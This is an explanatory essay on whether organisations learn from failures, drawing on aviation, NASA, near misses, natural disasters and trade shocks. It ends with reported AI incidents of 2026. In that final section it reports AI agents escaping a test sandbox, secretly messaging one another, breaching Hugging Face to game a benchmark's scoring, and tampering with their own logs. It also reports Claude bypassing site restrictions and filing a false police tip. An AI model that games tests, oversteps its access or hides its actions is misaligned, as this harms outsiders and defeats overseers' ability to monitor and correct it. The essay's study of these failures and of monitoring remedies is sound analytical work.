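University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) claimed that organisations that fail spectacularly often flourish in the long run. But the study measured the success of launches, and an organisation that shuts down after a failure has no later launches to count. The Space Review reports that new companies' rockets failed on 57% of second flights but only 33% of third flights. It attributes this improvement as much to companies that did not survive their second launch as to learning.

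*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) is a study of which accidents airlines learn the most from. It covers 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents between 1983 and 1997. Haunschild and Sullivan used official investigation reports to sort the causes into 23 categories, then tested whether an airline's record over the previous three years predicted its later rate of accidents and incidents.

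The number of earlier events made little difference. Each additional one lowered an airline's rate by only about 0.04 per 100,000 departures, against an average of about 4. The variety of their causes mattered much more, with a one-standard-deviation increase associated with a rate about 1.7 lower. The two effects are hard to separate, because airlines with more events also tended to have more varied ones. Variety also helped largely those airlines that flew few types of aircraft.

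An airline executive told Haunschild and Sullivan about two dissimilar accidents with a common cause. A pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to put back the engines' drive covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline compared the accidents instead of just blaming the pilot and the mechanics, and found that they had all been hurrying because the company put so much emphasis on leaving on time.

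An airline's experience of one kind of error usually did not reduce later errors of the same kind, except in accidents with a single cause. Airlines also did not seem to learn more from more severe accidents, since those whose earlier events had been severe had higher accident rates afterwards. This may be because badly run airlines have worse and more frequent accidents.

### How random data can look like learning

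*The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a paper in Strategy Science, identifies a flaw in how researchers usually measure whether organisations learn from failure. Researchers typically predict the outcome of each attempt from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. If the chance of failure falls as earlier failures accumulate, they conclude that the organisation learned.

The method can show learning where there is none. For example, a machine might fail at random once in a hundred runs and never improve. Between its third and fourth failures, the number of past failures stays at three while the number of past successes rises until the next failure. The same pattern occurs between any two consecutive failures, so for a given number of past failures, successes appear to lead to failure. But the machine does not fail more often as its successes accumulate, so the estimated effect of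 past failures offsets this, making them appear protective. When the researchers ran the method on 1,000 sets of random data, most results were statistically significant.

The researchers then applied the standard method to data on real liver transplants in the United States, counting a death within a day as a failure. The method suggested that hospitals learned from these deaths, but it suggested about twice as much learning on data in which the deaths were random.

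Using a better method that covered only recent operations, they found no direct evidence of learning in more than 111,000 transplants. If a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was about 70% more likely to die that soon too, though the estimate is imprecise. Deaths further back, up to ten operations earlier, generally made no difference. Transplants at a centre were about nine days apart on average, so this test covers roughly three months and could miss a centre that took a year to change its procedures.

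The paper lists both Madsen and Desai's study and Haunschild and Sullivan's as examples of the standard approach, but it reran neither. The objection is more serious for Madsen and Desai's rocket study, which counted all successes and failures to date. Haunschild and Sullivan used a three-year window, which is close to the remedy the paper recommends, and their main result is about the variety of causes, not the number of failures. Neither study is strong enough to show that failures generally make organisations safer.

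### Why aviation learned

American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 3.8 in 1981–86, according to figures that Haunschild and Sullivan reprint. Better aircraft and navigation explain part of this, but aviation is also unusually well placed to learn from accidents. Airlines fly the same few types of aircraft thousands of times a day, so an uncorrected fault soon reappears. A government agency separate from the airlines investigates crashes and publishes its findings. Regulators can then require every airline to make a repair, including those that have had no accident.

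One company's knowledge of a flaw may not help another if no one enforces the repair. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators discovered that British Airways had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made them.

Outside bodies seem to matter on the railways too. Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, studied US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 and found that the railroads learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own. They learned these lessons through regulation and outside investigators' recommendations. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

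Investigators also need people to tell them what happened. According to a review on LSE's blog, Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* describes the rules that make it easier to report errors in aviation, where misconduct is a sensitive subject. Punishment discourages such reports. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives how many failures in their organisations deserved blame. They usually said 2% to 5% but admitted treating 70% to 90% as blameworthy, so many failures go unreported.

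Even a clear report may leave the cause uncertain. *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (Stockholm School of Economics, 2020) describes a review that found less opportunity to learn when outcomes are a poor guide to how well people did the work. For example, a surgeon may do everything right and still lose a patient. Horck's review of 49 studies, *Interactions between the context of a health-care organisation and failure* (2024), found that workload also affects learning. A nurse who fixes a problem and hurries to the next patient may have no time to report it.

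Organisations sometimes fail to apply remedies that have been known for decades. In April 2010 an explosion killed 29 men at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, after a small methane fire ignited coal dust that had built up for miles. According to the investigators' report, which The Pump Handle quotes, the company could have contained the fire with basic measures such as ventilation, clearing coal dust and maintaining water sprays, but all of these had failed. HealthLeaders contrasts the mine with one in Kentucky that gave off 25% more methane but had not had a death since it opened in 2004.

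An airliner stays in service for decades, but developers replace their AI models every few months, so the next failure may come from a system quite unlike the one investigators examined. A lesson about one model's quirks may be obsolete before anyone publishes it, though lessons about how a company checks its systems may outlast several models.

### How lessons fade

Madsen was surprised that mines went back to their old level of danger within five years. He suggests staff turnover as one reason, since 37% of mining employees leave their jobs each year. If everyone were equally likely to leave, about 40% of those present at an accident would still be there after two years, and 10% after five.

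People who stay may also change their priorities. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that a serious error pushes a firm towards safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency and innovation. They studied 146 drug companies between 1997 and 2004. The Becker's Hospital Review article *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* explains that companies ran larger clinical trials after a serious drug error and published more about the results. Over time, public attention moved on, managers felt falsely secure because no other error had occurred, and new products or cost cuts began to seem more urgent.

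*Study examines why organizations repeat big mistakes* (University of Texas at Austin, 2016) extends the finding to "organizations across all industries", including NASA and the oil company BP. The extension is a conjecture because the sample contained only drug companies, although the coal mines show a similar pattern.

If an organisation relearns safety only through accidents, people have to keep getting hurt for it to stay safe. A physical change lasts longer because nobody has to remember why it was made. A guard bolted over a machine's blades still protects a worker who joined long after the injury that prompted it, as long as nobody removes it to save time.

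### Lucky escapes

Flight Safety Foundation (2022) points out that airlines relying on accidents for their lessons have less to learn from as they become safer. They could also learn from near misses, which are much more common and harm nobody, but people often find near misses reassuring rather than treating them as warnings.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Ratings after a near miss were similar to those after a success and significantly different from those after a failure, although only chance had kept the near miss from being a failure. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss made riskier choices than people who did not. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability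 of failure.

A lucky escape is usually only weak evidence that a hazard is less dangerous than people feared. Suppose engineers think that a fault destroys either 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 of the flights on which it occurs, and consider these rates equally likely. They should put the risk to the next flight with the fault at 5.5%. One safe flight with the fault should reduce that estimate to about 5.3%, and 20 safe flights should reduce it to about 2.2%. If they had believed that the fault could not occur, its first appearance should have made them more worried, even though the flight landed safely.

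How people interpret a near miss affects what they do next. Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* quotes a later paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, which found that people underestimate a danger if they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* reports that people take substantially fewer precautions when told that good work prevented the accident. When told that only luck prevented it, they take about as many precautions as people who know of no near miss, so neither account made people more cautious in these experiments.

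Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a company's customer records and fails only because its password expired that morning. Managers who read that "access controls prevented any loss" may give the agent more access. If they read that the attempt would have succeeded a day earlier, they may at least leave its access unchanged.

*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that airlines became safer after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but after near misses only when the danger was obvious. The study covered 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, according to Newswise. Airlines therefore miss many useful warnings, because crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of flights and very few of those errors lead to an accident.

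Leaders can make near misses easier to recognise. Design World's *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) describes a study of NASA in which people recognised more near misses when the agency emphasised a project's significance and its leaders stressed safety. But recognising a problem is not enough to prevent a disaster. Before the Challenger disaster, NASA's engineers had recognised the fault, investigated it repeatedly and recorded what they found.

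### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had first found damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any such damage, but NASA accepted a small amount as normal because the shuttle had returned safely and each joint had a second ring as a backup. NASA raised the amount it would accept as later flights came back with more damage.

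In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. She argued that engineers and managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the common belief that managers had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. They examined the damage each time, explained in writing why the risk was acceptable, and used the next safe landing as evidence that they had been right. NASA had repeated small failures and a procedure for studying them, yet it grew more confident while the joint remained dangerous.

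The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA about the cold and urged it to wait. According to Motherboard's *How Mistakes Were Made*, NASA manager Larry Mulloy replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?"

People who study only failures can miss what distinguishes them from successes. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers had trouble showing that cold contributed to O-ring damage, because damage had occurred on warm days as well as cool ones. The pattern became obvious when the commission that investigated the disaster also looked at the undamaged flights. All four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F (17°C) or below had O-ring damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

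Challenger's launch was also far outside NASA's experience. The coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and Challenger's was about 25 degrees colder. Even if the earlier flights had shown the joint was safe in mild weather, they could not have shown it was safe near freezing.

### National income after disasters

Countries might gain from disasters in other ways, although they have no single management that can investigate and order a repair. Mark Skidmore and Hideki Toya (2002), in *Do Natural Disasters Promote Long-Run Growth?*, compared 89 countries. Those with more storms, floods and other climatic disasters grew faster between 1960 and 1990 and gained more in education and productivity. Skidmore and Toya suggest that education becomes a relatively better investment where storms threaten buildings and machines, and that rebuilding encourages firms to adopt newer technology.

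The comparison cannot establish that the disasters caused the growth. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all lie in the path of typhoons and all grew very fast in that period, but their growth had many other causes. And a factory owner who replaces flooded machines with better ones could have upgraded without a flood and sold the old machines.

In *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2014), Solomon Hsiang and Amir Jina used weather records to reconstruct each country's exposure to some 6,700 tropical cyclones between 1950 and 2008. They then compared each country's growth before and after a storm, instead of comparing such different countries with each other. This is a better test because a country's geography and institutions change slowly, while the year a cyclone strikes is largely a matter of chance.

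Researchers studying cyclones found that incomes fell below their earlier trend and did not recover within twenty years. A cyclone more severe than 90% of those in the data left income per person 7.4% lower two decades later. Both rich and poor countries suffered lasting losses.

People who live through such a loss may not notice it. An income of 100 that grows by 2% a year reaches about 149 in twenty years. A country that ends up 7.4% below that level still reaches about 138. Its citizens are much richer than before the storm, and a politician may credit the rebuilding, but they would have been richer still without the storm.

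Hsiang and Jina also found smaller losses in countries with more experience of cyclones. These countries may have learned to build stronger houses or evacuate people sooner. But the savings would count as a gain only if they exceeded what the earlier storms cost.

Other researchers have found neither lasting gains nor lasting losses. In *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth*, Eduardo Cavallo, Sebastian Galiani and colleagues (2013) compared each country hit by a disaster with a weighted average of similar countries that had not been hit. Only extremely large disasters seemed to reduce output, and that result depended on two disasters that were followed by political revolutions. Economists therefore still disagree about how long the losses last, but of these three studies, only the one with the weakest comparison found a gain.

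### Places that lost their factories

Import competition is a closer parallel to job loss from AI than a storm is, because it too can last for years. From the 1990s, and especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, Chinese imports displaced many goods that American factories had made. Economists had generally expected workers who lost their jobs to find other work or move away.

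David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson tested this by comparing local areas that had specialised in the affected goods with areas that had not. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), they followed these areas until 2019, almost a decade after the growth in import competition had levelled off. The more exposed areas still had lower employment rates and incomes per person. The fall in overall employment was about 86% as large as the fall in manufacturing employment, so other jobs had replaced few of those lost. The damage was worse in areas with fewer college graduates and a narrower range of industries.

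Consumers across the country gained from cheaper goods. But even with generous estimates of that benefit, a substantial fraction of local areas seem to have ended up with lower real incomes. A claim that "America" gained from the shock would combine the savings of people who bought cheaper furniture with the losses of people who used to make it.

*Places versus People* (2025), a later paper by the same three economists and two colleagues, used records that follow individual workers. It found that the number of jobs in exposed areas more than recovered after 2010, although the share of people in work stayed low. Young adults and immigrants filled most of the new jobs, often in relatively low-paid services such as retail and hospitality. The former factory workers rarely moved into these jobs and never fully recovered their lost earnings.

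AI might do less local damage than imports did if it mainly displaces office workers in large cities, which have many other employers. But if it displaced similar workers everywhere at once, moving to another city would not help them.

### A repeat, a larger flood and a different failure

Preparing for a flood like the last one is much easier than preparing for a larger one. *The challenge of unprecedented floods and droughts in risk management* (Kreibich et al., 2022, *Nature*) covers 45 pairs of events, 26 of floods and 19 of droughts. The two events in each pair struck the same area, on average about 16 years apart. Local experts compared them by how severe the hazard was, how many people and how much property were exposed, how vulnerable they were, and how much harm resulted.

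Better risk management generally reduced the harm. But when the second event was much more severe than the first, it almost always did more damage, because it exceeded what people had designed their defences to handle. For example, floods overtopped levees, and droughts lasted longer than reservoirs could supply water.

A levee works almost perfectly until the river rises above it, and then hardly at all. Suppose a town that floods when the river reaches 4 metres builds a levee 5 metres high. The levee would protect the town from a 4.5-metre flood but might not help in a 6-metre one. The larger flood could even do more damage than it would have without the levee, if people had built homes behind it because the land looked safe.

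The Japanese town of Taro lost hundreds of people to tsunamis in 1896 and 1933, and afterwards built a sea wall about 10 metres high. In 2011 a larger tsunami went over the wall and killed more than a hundred people.

In two of the 45 pairs, the second event was more severe but did less harm: the floods in Barcelona in 1995 and 2018, and those along the Danube in Germany and Austria in 2002 and 2013. Kreibich and colleagues credit better governance and heavy investment in several kinds of protection at once. These cases show that people can prepare for an event worse than the last one, but seldom do. The data include no comparable areas that escaped the first event, so they cannot show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

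An organisation can fully repair one fault and still suffer a disaster from another. NASA redesigned the booster joint after Challenger, and no shuttle was lost to that fault again. In January 2003, however, a piece of insulating foam broke off during the launch of the shuttle Columbia and damaged its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. Foam had also come off Atlantis during a launch the year before, but that mission succeeded, and strategy+business describes NASA's investigation of it as minimal. NASA still had the habit of treating a safe return as proof that a known fault was harmless. After Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes.

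Airlines similarly pay more attention to risks that have already caused accidents than to those that might cause future ones, Madsen told The Daily Universe (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). A repair usually protects only against the fault that prompted it. Changes to how an organisation investigates faults, or to who can stop a launch, are more likely to protect against a fault nobody has seen before.

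## What institutions changed after AI incidents

In 2026 AI agents broke into other companies' computers and sent a false tip to a police website. AI tools also found software flaws faster than programmers could fix them. Some institutions changed their practices within weeks. To judge whether they gained, one can ask about each case what happened, who was harmed, whether anyone diagnosed the cause, what lasting changes followed, and whether those changes would help against a larger event.

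### Software flaws found by AI

Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic had an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can repair important software before attackers have a similar model. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

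Within about six weeks, some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The counts for those projects fell steeply between discovery and repair:

| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
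|---|---|
| High or critical by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical, reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Of those reported, patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers asked to receive before anyone had checked them. Anthropic pointed out that it was still early in the 90 days finders usually allow for a repair, and that it probably didn't know about some patches. But it conceded that maintainers were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

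In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it odd that almost nothing had been patched and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. A later count by the security researcher Patrick Garrity found that, as of September, Anthropic had disclosed only 10% of the flaws it had found, and fewer than 1% had been fixed.

Organisations that fix their own code are much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and companies using a publicly available Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. When Anthropic expanded the project, it pledged to shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

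Institutions have a better chance of gaining from a software flaw found by AI than from any other AI-driven stressor of 2026. Finding a flaw harms nobody, unlike a crash or a fraud. The finder can point to the faulty code, which settles the cause, and can test the repair by trying the same attack again. The supplier can then send the repair to every user. The repair also doesn't depend on anyone remembering the flaw, whereas the safety gains that followed a fatal accident in American coal mines disappeared within about five years.

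### Repairing flaws before attackers find them

The gain depends on users getting repairs before attackers, who can also use AI, exploit the flaw. Bloomberg News reported that several unauthorised users got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. In one independent test, all eight open-source models tried also identified one of the flaws Anthropic had publicised.

Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws that nobody knows about. Each month attackers find a share a of the flaws still open, and defenders repair a share r. If both rates stay constant, attackers are first to reach roughly

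a/(a + r)

of the flaws. If attackers find 5% a month and defenders repair 20%, attackers reach 200 flaws first and defenders 800. If defenders repair only 1% a month, attackers reach about 830.

Without AI tools, attackers might have found 0.1% of the flaws a month, or about 113 in ten years rather than 200. The program's users therefore suffer more attacks over the decade than they would have without the tools, although none of the original flaws remain at the end. To keep the total down to 113, defenders would have to repair about 39% of the flaws a month.

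But defenders cannot choose whether AI that finds flaws exists. If attackers will have it anyway, raising the repair rate from 1% to 20% a month keeps attackers from reaching about 630 flaws first. Project Glasswing could therefore be well worth doing even if society loses overall from such AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks.

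Defenders who hurry can also break the systems they are repairing. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA). The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the patching of flaws that AI had found. According to the Associated Press, the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, and Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

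An outage caused by a patch harms the people who rely on the system. The agency gains from the outage only if it changes how it installs patches, for instance by testing each one on a few machines first. This rule would matter more in a larger emergency, when the pressure to skip it would also be greatest.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps data secret and lets computers verify whom they are dealing with. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. They found them independently while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are as old as the cryptography itself. The companies told the US government first, are withholding their methods, and see no immediate threat to the public.

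Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the notice and a report that British officials had confirmed the discovery and also saw no immediate threat.

The remedy already existed. Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the most widely used methods of exchanging keys and signing messages. The US standards agency, NIST, began a competition for replacements in 2016 and published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The NSA's own transition plan already had a deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

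The AI findings made migration more urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own to take several more years and now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. The gain, if there is one, is the time saved, which was possible only because people had spent years preparing for a different threat that had not yet done any harm.

In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptographic algorithms, because the world was already replacing them (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was responding to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which announced an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures. The attack affected no system in use, so people learned of the weakness before anyone depended on HAWK.

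Green explains on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that an attack like the one on HAWK is easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. Outsiders cannot check the December findings this way. Secrecy gives defenders time, but most organisations that have to pay for the migration must take the reason for it on trust.

The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in order to read it later. If a hospital moves to quantum-resistant encryption next year, the change will not protect medical records they have already copied. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that some equipment organisations buy today may also be impossible to secure later.

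The migration should help against quantum computers as well as the newly found weaknesses, which makes it unusually useful against a larger event. It also creates a new dependence, because two of NIST's first three standards rely on mathematical problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If an AI system found a general way to solve those problems, organisations that had just migrated could all become vulnerable at once. Being able to replace any algorithm quickly would be a more durable gain than moving to one particular set, and Otto calls this agility the real measure of readiness.

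### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No one had told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal research model that ran with fewer safeguards than the company's public products.

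The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit software flaws. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages on an internal service, and 93% of the tasks they discussed in those messages were among the 198.

OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the two groups counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of these agents joined the attack. By the time of the attack, the agents could already produce the expected answers by cheating. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so that they could make their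 answers look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were trying to fool.

Much of the harm fell on outsiders who had not agreed to take part in the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and an account at a third service. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets, but the company still had to rebuild the affected machines and replace its credentials.

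OpenAI had smaller incidents to learn from before the breach. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage of the internal service. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the message board, and OpenAI resumed its tests. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and within a few days they had breached Hugging Face.

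Those six weeks show that small incidents do not reliably prevent larger ones. The July repair restored the service and closed the routes that engineers knew about, but the people in charge of the repair did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. The decision in June to let the test continue resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA before the Challenger disaster, but NASA's engineers had studied their fault for years, while OpenAI's staff had seen theirs for only a few weeks and did not yet understand how serious it was.

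Hugging Face detected the breach, which OpenAI had not noticed, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI's diagnosis was unusually detailed. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their environment and getting around its limits. Agents given impossible tasks had no safe way to give up, and they accepted goals from one another too readily. OpenAI also found that it already had a remedy, monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run them on these tests. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood was narrower because OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. Forlini notes that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had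 given the agents.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or tests a tool-using model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the breach. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company has also set clearer rules for who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. These rules could last if OpenAI keeps them even when they delay a release. OpenAI also paused some training, but it designed the pause to be temporary, and it launched its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, on 4 September.

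OpenAI reports that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but the company improved the monitors by looking for the kinds of behaviour that occurred in this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. The monitors also depend on records of what a model was thinking and doing, and METR and Redwood found that the agents had put much effort into tampering with the logs of their own actions.

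On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models, like OpenAI's, had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Meta made a similar disclosure, and the BBC reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in a security test.

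Four developers had therefore made similar mistakes at about the same time. Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so OpenAI's incident may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. That would be a limited gain for the industry, since the other companies' models had already got out.

In a later assessment, Anthropic emphasised that its models had never strayed from the exercises they were given, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. But when researchers changed one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new tool that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The tool blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

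### A false tip to the police

That tool would probably not have prevented the next incident Anthropic disclosed, because the model had internet access by design. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times.

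The tip did little harm because the website's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives. Anthropic had no part in that safeguard. On another site, the same behaviour could have sent investigators after a false lead or given a grieving family false hope.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incident with others in which Claude worked around restrictions on websites, some run by US government agencies. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of the outcome, but not of the risk. The research on near misses suggests that managers who hear mainly that nothing bad happened tend to take fewer precautions.

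Anthropic classed most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task and gets around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI had found the same tendency in its agents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make this less likely and has cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

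Cutting web access protects strangers from Anthropic's tests immediately, but customers' agents can still affect them because those agents work on live websites. Tests without web access may also miss behaviour that appears only on live sites, unless Anthropic builds realistic copies. The change in training matters more for a larger event. To show that this change worked, Anthropic would have to give old and new models the same impossible tasks and compare how often they stop.

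### Limited capability as the main protection

Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. In a review published on 20 October, METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

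METR's finding makes a mild outcome weaker evidence of institutional strength. If an agent fails to do serious damage because it isn't capable enough, a more capable successor may do it under the same company procedures. A year with only small incidents could mean either that safeguards had improved or that no model had yet been able to defeat them.

Suppose safeguards stop 90% of dangerous attempts, and a model succeeds in 1% of the attempts that get past them. One attempt in 1,000 then causes serious harm. If the next model succeeds in half of the attempts that get past, the figure rises to one in 20. Just to keep the risk at one in 1,000, the company would have to learn enough from incidents to stop 99.8% of attempts, letting through a fiftieth as many as before.

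METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders who rely on a company's published lessons may therefore overestimate what it has learned.

### The White House Accord and its causes

On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

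The Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the breach of Hugging Face, but the timing alone doesn't show that it was a response to the summer's incidents. Some politicians did respond directly to the breach. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that on 23 July two members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and named the incident as an example. Alabama's attorney general later sent OpenAI a subpoena. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the breaches had led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs on AI.

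But people had already made the calls they renewed, and a bill that appears two days after a disclosure was probably conceived before it. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. Work on an appeal with that many signatures may also have begun before the breach became public.

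Other events in September could have led to the Accord even without an incident. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety reported a surge in public attention to AI risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in an essay for pacing frontier AI development. Companies may also prefer a voluntary agreement to a binding law.

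These causes may also have reinforced each other. A resignation letter about dangerous AI probably gets more attention after agents have broken into another company, and a breach gets more attention when an insider says it is part of a pattern. In that case, nobody can say how much each cause contributed. Drafts of the Accord from before and after 21 July would be better evidence than the order of events, because they could show whether negotiators added or strengthened commitments in response to the breach.

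The commitments are mixed evidence that officials learned from what went wrong in July. Outside auditors could have asked why OpenAI ran monitors on much of its internal work but not on its riskiest tests. But officials could have chosen auditors and safety teams without diagnosing the failure, as they might for any industry that had lost public trust. The auditors' value in a larger crisis will depend on whether they can see internal tests, including failures that a company would rather withhold, and whether anyone must act on what they find.

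The Accord is voluntary, so a company could withdraw or do the minimum once attention fades, as the drug companies did with their safety work. A contract with an auditor might outlast public interest by a year or two, but a legal duty would be harder to abandon.

### Who has to report an incident

By the end of 2025, legislators in the European Union, California and New York had already adopted the binding duties to report AI incidents, so the incidents of 2026 did not cause their adoption.

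| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
| Who reports | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models | Large developers of frontier models |
| In force | Since August 2025 for the models; later for many high-risk systems | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
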